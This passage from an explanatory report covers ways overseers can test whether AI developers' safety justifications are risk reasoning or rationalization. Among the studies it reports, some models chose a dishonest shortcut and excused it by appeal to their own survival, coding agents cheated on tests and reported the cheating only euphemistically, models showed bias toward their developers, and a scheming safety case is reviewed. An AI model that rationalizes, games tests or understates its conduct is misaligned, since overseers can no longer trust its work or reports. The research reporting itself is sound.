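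Ozer and Nti predicted that answers in which a model chose the shortcut would contain more neutralizations, and tested this on 300 answers from the three models that ever chose it. Shortcut answers contained 3.23 techniques on average, and honest answers 0.02. Denial of responsibility appeared in 98% of the shortcut answers and necessity in 94%. One DeepSeek answer included the statement that "a one-day delay seems minor compared to my own survival". The ratio between the two averages was 146, but it fell to 32 when Ozer and Nti counted every label that either AI coder assigned. The difference is large either way, but the exact ratio depends on a handful of labels in the honest answers.

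The study shows that AI models from different developers can apply these categories to short answers much as a careful person would. But the task was easier than coding company statements. Each answer ended with an explicit choice, so the coders knew whether the model had taken the shortcut and may have looked harder for excuses when it had. Honest answers contained almost nothing that resembled an excuse, whereas an honest company under criticism may write the same sentence as a dishonest one. The prompt also told the models to imagine stress and fear, which encouraged excuses.

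Another part of the study shows why keyword searches are a poor substitute for reading. Ozer and Nti measured how often AI agents that cheated on coding tasks with a contradictory test told the user about the conflict. A keyword search found 95 reports that mentioned it. Two AI coders who read all the reports found 259 that disclosed it at least partly, often in bland terms such as "compatibility value". A keyword search could miss a company's euphemisms in the same way.

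Even accurately coded text can be a poor predictor of conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated on 103 of 120 programming tasks.

### How small errors change conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how coding errors affect research findings. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 AI models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic views than another's. The best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing, tasks that are closer to coding neutralization techniques.

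Those models are now well behind the best available, and the researchers found that better models make fewer such errors. But even very accurate models still made some, particularly when the real difference between two groups was small.

They also showed that by deliberately choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could find a statistically significant difference where none existed for 94.4% of the hypotheses. A campaign group could use this to make a company look evasive, or the company could commission a study that cleared it. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. They found that using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, which was better than mixing human and AI labels without a statistical correction. However, such a small sample will miss many real differences.

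### Using a developer's model on its own statements

An AI company's model has a potential conflict of interest when it codes that company's statements. In the preregistered study *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favor their creators. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had AI models grade how favorable each answer was. Their measure adjusts for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favorable to every company. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favorable to it and entirely unfavorable to the others.

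| Company | Bias toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the other three are consistent with no bias. The effects are modest and may be shrinking, since the newest models from the four biased companies tended to be the least biased. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias. They suggest it might also come from something like training on employees' writing.

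Discussing a scandal is a different task from applying a codebook. Finke and Casper also checked the models that graded the answers, and found no sign that these models graded more leniently when a story concerned their own developer. Each grader had a detailed rubric, which may have left less room for bias. This is encouraging for automated coding, but the margins of error still allow a small bias, up to 0.045 for DeepSeek.

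Instructions may not remove such a bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that GPT-4o had no preference for its own name when it was not told which model it was. It strongly preferred "GPT" when told it was ChatGPT, and "Gemini" when told it was Gemini. Telling Gemini to be neutral did not reduce its preference. Leaving a model's identity out of the prompt is an easy precaution, but some Claude models in Finke and Casper's study identified Anthropic as their developer without being asked.

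A developer's model should therefore never be the only coder of that developer's statements. Ozer and Nti similarly used coders from two companies, so that no answer was coded only by a model from its own developer. Researchers can also check the results for bias. Suppose Claude flags 12% of Anthropic's claims and 18% of OpenAI's, while GPT does the reverse. People who don't know which company made each claim can then code the ones on which the models disagree. If they mostly agree with GPT about Anthropic's claims and with Claude about OpenAI's, each model has flagged too few of its own developer's claims.

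## Testing whether a justification is risk reasoning or rationalization

Nearly every developer that releases a model describes it as safe enough to release. Most would say so whether or not it was true, so the statement should hardly change anyone's mind about the risk. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. It is the probability that a developer would make the statement if the risk were acceptable, divided by the probability that it would make it if the risk were unacceptable.

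An overseer multiplies the odds that the risk is acceptable by a ratio: how often developers make a given statement when the risk is acceptable, divided by how often they make it when the risk is unacceptable. Suppose the odds start out even. If developers make a statement in 95% of acceptable cases and 90% of unacceptable ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and the probability that the risk is acceptable rises from 50% to only 51%. If they make a different statement in 80% of acceptable cases and 20% of unacceptable ones, the ratio is 4, and the probability rises to 80%.

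Developer A, which cancels launches after bad tests, released all of its acceptable models but only 2 of its 10 dangerous ones. It was therefore five times as likely to claim that the benefits outweigh the risks when a model was acceptable as when it was dangerous (100% versus 20%, a ratio of 5). Developer B never cancels a launch, so it is equally likely to make the claim in either case, a ratio of 1.

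The overseer's starting probability also matters. If an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is acceptable, hearing a statement that developers are four times as likely to make when the risk is acceptable as when it isn't should raise that to only 31%. Silence can also be evidence. If developers publish a test result in 90% of acceptable cases and 30% of unacceptable ones, they withhold it in 10% and 70% of those cases respectively, so withholding it should lower an overseer's probability from 50% to 12.5%.

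Nobody knows these percentages for real statements by AI companies, but the arithmetic is still useful because it makes an overseer ask how often a careless developer would have said the same thing. The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent items with ratios of 4 would raise a probability of 50% to 94%, but two paragraphs by the same press officer provide little more evidence than one.

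An overseer therefore needs the kind of evidence that careless developers seldom produce. Seven tests can help find it, and they don't include asking managers whether they were objective.

### Why sincere managers can rationalize

People sometimes weigh evidence to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one, which psychologists call directional motivated reasoning. According to *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, which summarizes research on political beliefs, the biases involved work mostly outside conscious awareness and persist even when people are encouraged to be objective.

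*Diverging Decisions*, a study of jury procedures, describes experiments in which mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit what they already believed, even after being warned not to. They were more likely to do this when they felt confident in the verdict they favored and when the evidence was ambiguous. Safety tests of AI models are often ambiguous, and in the last weeks before a launch most managers probably already favor one decision. Demanding longer explanations may not help, since the reasons jurors give after a verdict can reflect the same bias as the verdict.

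People also find respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, present six studies of people who had to choose between individuals and were drawn to judge them by social group. The participants masked this bias by citing more acceptable criteria.

### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers in several industries have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to write them too. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, most likely because fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review*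 in 2009.

British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team finished it, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team then rated one of these, the fire hazard that eventually destroyed the aircraft, as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

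The conclusion that the Nimrod was safe had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the safety case would have reached it as readily if the aircraft had been dangerous. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases tended to give "the answer which the customer or designer wants" and that auditors looked at process instead of substance. He had earlier recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

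An inquiry into one crash can't show how often safety cases go wrong, since nobody examines the sound ones as closely. Haste and poor management also contributed to this failure. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when engineers use them properly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the engineer Nancy Leveson made the same complaint. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an unbiased safety case.

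An AI developer that writes its own safety case has the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the developer's goal may be to demonstrate safety rather than to find out whether the system is safe. Its staff might then, for example, test a model's hacking ability on tasks less likely to reveal it.

### Setting the criterion first

A developer that sets its pass mark before seeing the result can't adjust the mark to fit the result. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment in which students chose between a man and a woman for police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers switched these qualifications for some of the students. On average, students favored the man whichever qualification he had. They discriminated less if they first had to decide which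 qualification mattered more.

One experiment with students is weak evidence, and many findings in this field and others have failed to replicate, as Tierney, Hardy and colleagues note in *Creative destruction in science*. Drug trials provide evidence from higher-stakes decisions. Each trial measures many outcomes, so researchers who choose the main one afterwards can pick whichever looks best. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) identified all the large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease that one American institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published after 2000, as The Publication Plan reports in *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials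 has increased* (2015).

The drop was strongly associated with registering trials in advance. A report in the BMJ (2015) adds that journals' preference for positive findings did not explain it. Registration may not account for the whole drop, because other things may also have changed, such as the quality of the existing treatments that new drugs had to beat.

To apply this test to a developer, an overseer needs a dated evaluation plan with a pass mark, and the date staff first saw any result. Developers usually evaluate early versions of a model, so they may know roughly what score to expect before they formally set the mark. The mark can also be so lax that almost any model would meet it. A developer that changes its criterion late may be honest, if it has found that the evaluation was broken.

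### Naming what would have stopped the launch

A justification is more informative if it specifies a result that would have led the developer to cancel or delay the deployment. The best record is a memo, written before the decision, that sets out these conditions, preferably accompanied by an example of an earlier launch that such conditions stopped.

Google DeepMind argues in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argues that causing such harm would take both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacks at least one of these. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They spent about four person-months on the review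 and had little contact with the company.

For each claim, two of the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in deployment. They did not put numbers on these judgments because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

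The safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, but Google DeepMind, like other developers, is trying to give its models some of them because they make products more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommended specifying in the safety case what behavior would invalidate it. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in a deployment decision or had written it only as research. If it was only research, it was not the reason for deploying the model, however good the argument is.

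A developer can easily pass this test by naming a condition that will almost never occur. If only 1% of unacceptable models would meet the stopping condition, the developer could still make its statement about the other 99%, and the ratio would be about 1.01. An overseer should ask how close the model came to the limit and how many earlier models would have exceeded it.

### Judging rivals by the same standard

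People tend to find an argument stronger when they already agree with its conclusion. A developer may therefore call a result reassuring when its own model produces it and alarming when a competitor's does. To test for this, an overseer can collect what the developer has written about rivals in blog posts, testimony and risk reports, swap the names, and check whether the developer accepts the same judgments about itself.

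Suppose a developer tells legislators in March that a rival's model is dangerous because it answers 4% of restricted biology questions. In June, the developer releases its own model, which answers 5%, and calls this a strong safety result. The developer may have a good explanation. For example, if the rival published its model's weights, nobody can withdraw that model, whereas the developer can switch off its own. Without such an explanation, the developer seems to have lowered its standard because it was launching its own model.

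Many companies avoid commenting on competitors, which leaves an overseer with nothing to compare. A developer can also be consistent by being equally lax about everyone. Critics should face the same test. A campaign group that objects when one company doesn't publish a system card should also object when other companies don't.

### Acting on the argument at a cost

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the further the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, the less detail the speaker can credibly convey. A developer and a regulator often want different things from a launch, so the regulator may need to look at what the developer gives up.

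A sacrifice is evidence of care if it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose that being known as careful is worth $200 million to any developer. A three-month delay costs a careful developer $100 million, because it would have spent much of that time on safety work anyway, but it costs a careless one $300 million. Only the careful developer gains by delaying, so the delay is good evidence of care. If the delay cost each of them $50 million, both would delay and nobody could tell them apart. Similarly, in Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can learn about a worker's ability from a degree that teaches nothing useful, provided that less able workers find the degree harder to earn.

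A developer's sacrifice also has to match its argument. A developer that blames its pace on competitors should support rules that bind every developer, and one that calls a danger urgent should spend money on reducing it. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to working with outside review organizations. They considered minimum staffing relatively cheap, but it could still be evidence of sincerity if a developer with no real interest in the goals would hate to pay for it.

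Useful records include budgets, staffing figures, lobbying disclosures and dated decisions to delay. They can mislead because a rich company can afford token measures, and because outsiders can't tell a delay for engineering reasons from a delay for safety. A small developer may sincerely believe its argument but have little to sacrifice. Even a large sacrifice shows only that the developer is sincere, and it can still be wrong about the risk.

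### Matching internal and public accounts

If managers gave one another the same reasons that they gave the public, the public reasons are less likely to have been invented for outsiders. Checking this requires meeting minutes, risk memos and messages from before the decision. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that its safety work on the Nimrod aircraft was complete when its own reports listed many hazards as open, and anyone who compared the two could have noticed the discrepancy.

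Internal records are easy to misread. Staff joke, exaggerate and argue, and one engineer's worried message isn't the company's view. A manager may also have answered the worry in an unrecorded meeting. Employees who expect a lawsuit write more carefully, so a company's records may match its public statements only because lawyers trained its staff to write carefully.

Agreement between the accounts rules out one kind of deception but not self-deception. The people who worked on the Nimrod appear to have believed that the aircraft was safe anyway, so a memo expressing that belief would have matched the official conclusion.

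### Scoring past predictions

A developer that repeatedly predicts low risk should have a record of its predictions and their outcomes. An overseer can calculate the record's Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score means the predictions were more accurate.

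Suppose that before each of ten launches, a developer predicts a 5% chance that users will get around its main safeguard within a month, and users do so after three of the launches. The developer's Brier score, where lower is better, is (3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10, or about 0.27. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and one who had no idea and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The developer did worse than both, so its next 5% estimate deserves little trust.

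This test needs a reliable count of incidents and predictions that include a number, a date and a clear definition of the event. Few companies publish such predictions. Someone other than the developer should score them.

Scoring predictions is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. If a developer puts the risk of one at 1 in 1,000 per launch and the true risk is 1 in 100, there is still an 82% chance that 20 launches will pass without any. If the developer's estimate were right, that chance would be 98%, only 1.2 times as high. A prediction can also look wrong because the developer acted on it, fixing the cause of a predicted failure before it happened.

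### Shifting ground

A company may defend itself with one claim until someone disproves it, then move to another. Kaptein and van Helvoort arranged their four categories of neutralization by how many other excuses each one leaves open.

| Defense | What it concedes | What the speaker can still say |
|---|---|---|
| It is not true | Nothing | Any of the other defenses |
| The norm is not decisive here | The facts | We had no choice, or we could not help it |
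| Circumstances forced us | The facts and the breach | We could not help it |
| We could not help it, because we lacked the knowledge, ability or will | The facts, the breach and at least part of the responsibility | Very little short of admitting guilt |

The techniques within each category follow the same principle. Someone who plays down a breach by pointing to worse offenders can later say that it happened only once, then that it could have been worse, that good deeds make up for it, and finally that they regret it.

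Kaptein and van Helvoort derived this order logically, not by observing companies. They point out that people need not start at the beginning or follow the sequence. An overseer therefore can't tell whether a developer is rationalizing just from whether its successive justifications follow this order.

In an invented example, a developer denies in January that its chatbot told a user to stop taking medication. After a newspaper prints the conversation in February, the developer says its policy allowed general health information. When the policy turns out to forbid such advice, the developer blames a contractor who supplied training data. In April it says its safety team was too small to check the data.

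The developer may have changed its answers innocently, because it learned new facts. It may have searched its records in January and found nothing because the user had deleted the conversation. Sticking to the January denial after February would have been worse. To check whether new facts explain the changes, an overseer needs to compare the date of each claim with the dates when the developer learned the relevant facts. If staff had seen the conversation before the January denial, new facts don't explain the change. It also helps to check whether the developer openly withdrew each claim or just stopped making it.

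The best sign may be whether the conclusion changes when the reasons for it fail. Someone reasoning about risk who loses an argument becomes less sure of the decision and may reverse it, while someone rationalizing keeps the decision and gives a new reason for it. This test misses a company that keeps repeating one bad excuse, and it can wrongly flag a company whose lawyers, engineers and press officers are answering different accusations at the same time.

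### Two justifications compared

The table applies the tests to Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, and to the replies of X, xAI and Elon Musk to complaints about Grok's sexualized images in January 2026. It uses only the public record.

| Test | Anthropic's pause commitment | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion set first | Partly. The old policy set one, and Anthropic replaced it before the situation it feared arose. Whether early results from new models prompted this is unknown | No. X's rules already banned such images, and Canada's privacy commissioner found no adequate assessment before launch |
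| Names what would have stopped it | Partly. Anthropic lists competitive situations in which it would delay, but no level of total risk | No |
| Same standard for rivals | Partly. It recommends the same rules for everyone, but assumes that it is more careful than others | Unknown |
| Acts on its argument at a cost | Little at first. Later it called for binding rules and delayed training by at least six weeks | Doubtful. X restricted the images, but under pressure from governments |
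| Internal and public accounts agree | Unknown. One critic recalls staff describing a firmer promise | Unknown |
| Past predictions scored | Barely. Anthropic grades its own safety goals, which are not forecasts of risk | No. X's European risk reports did not mention Grok, so there was nothing to score |
| Defense keeps its ground | Mostly. The old policy already contained the argument about competitors, though Anthropic widened it | Doubtful. Within about two weeks, the replies blamed users, censors and hackers |

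Anthropic's justification does better, but some of the difference comes from comparing different kinds of text. Anthropic prepared a policy and chose when to publish it, while X and Musk were answering a scandal day by day. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic's policy with xAI's safety framework, or Musk's posts with what Anthropic's executives wrote in the first days of a crisis.

The replies about Grok also followed no particular order. They came from different speakers and partly answered different complaints, so the table entry is "doubtful" rather than "no".

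Counting passes would be a mistake because the tests overlap and some matter more than others. Anthropic's later delay is stronger evidence than its list of situations, since any developer could have written the list. The two "unknown" entries for internal accounts are the most likely to change the assessment. Anthropic's internal discussion before February might show that managers decided to drop the commitment before looking for reasons. xAI's messages might show that engineers raised the danger and managers weighed it, or that nobody thought about it.

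### Learning to write for the tests

Once companies know what overseers look for in a justification, they will include it. Suppose that at first 60% of developers with acceptable products name a stopping point, compared with 15% of those with unacceptable ones. An overseer who thinks a product is 50% likely to be acceptable can then raise that estimate to 80% when the developer names a stopping point. After a few years, communications departments have learned to include one, and the figures are 95% and 90%. Seeing a stopping point now raises the overseer's estimate from 50% to only 51%.

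British safety cases seem to have gone this way. In his speech, Haddon-Cave complained that people wrote them only to comply, in a repetitive and mechanical format. He cited Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which heard similar evidence about the railways. One witness, a former railway inspector, told Cullen that auditors had tended to check paperwork instead of what was happening on the ground.

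Tests that depend on wording will become unreliable soonest, because a company can add a stopping point to a launch post in an afternoon. It can't as easily produce a three-year record of accurate forecasts or a launch that it canceled. Overseers can also make their reviews harder to prepare for by examining a few decisions in depth, without announcing which ones, and by interviewing the engineers who did the work. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, so that the developer's framing doesn't limit what they look for.

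Imitation also has a benefit, because a developer that names a stopping point for show has still written down a norm that outsiders can hold it to at the next launch. If the stopping point is in a safety framework, violating it may now be illegal in some places.

### Punishing candor

A company that publishes its reasoning gives critics more to attack than one that publishes nothing. When Google DeepMind released its safety case, Barrett and colleagues found many faults in it. They acknowledged that such criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and tried to limit this by praising the disclosure and noting that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

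Suppose a company finds a flaw, and admitting it would cost $10 million in fines and lost sales. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes the flaw, which would cost $30 million, so silence costs $6 million on average. A company that cares only about money will stay silent. It would admit the flaw if doing so cost less than $6 million, or if exposure cost $60 million, which would raise the average cost of silence to $12 million.

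Overseers can therefore encourage candor by punishing concealment much more harshly than an admitted mistake. They can also judge the admission separately from the harm. A developer who writes that it skipped a test and should not have gives evidence of a breach, but also evidence that it reports its breaches. Haddon-Cave's recommended reforms after the Nimrod crash included a "Reporting Culture" and a "Just Culture". These terms usually mean that people can report errors without fear, while reckless conduct still has consequences.

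Leniency needs a limit, because otherwise a company could confess after every launch and change nothing. A regulator should give more credit to an admission that includes something an outsider can check, such as the date by which the developer will run the missing test, and less credit each time the developer admits the same failing again. Even if the regulator is lenient, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will use admissions against developers, so some loss of candor is probably unavoidable.

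### Records that are hard to stage

Internal documents written before a dispute are the hardest evidence to stage. To plant reassuring memos, a company would have to guess which launch would later be disputed, and the employees who took part could testify about it. Subpoenas can make companies release such documents, as happened in the tobacco litigation, but usually years after the decision, and opposing lawyers choose which passages to quote. Companies can also limit what exists by deleting messages automatically or moving sensitive discussions to phone calls, so an overseer should ask about the deletion policy as well as the documents.

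Whistleblower reports are informative partly because an employee who risks a career to make an accusation probably believes it. The accusation may still be wrong, since one employee may see only part of a decision or have a grievance. A report is much stronger if it names documents the overseer can request, because the evidence then no longer depends on the employee's word.

A company can stage an external review by choosing the reviewer, the questions and the access. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod work was external in name only. In contrast, Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps using mostly public documents, and Google DeepMind did not control their conclusions. A review is more convincing when the reviewers publish what they asked to see and what the company refused to show them. When secrecy is justified, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose that further evidence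 exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

If an overseer can obtain only one record, the best choice may be the last risk memo written before managers approved the launch. A memo that lists the results still pending is more useful, because the overseer can then find out what those results were and how managers responded to them.
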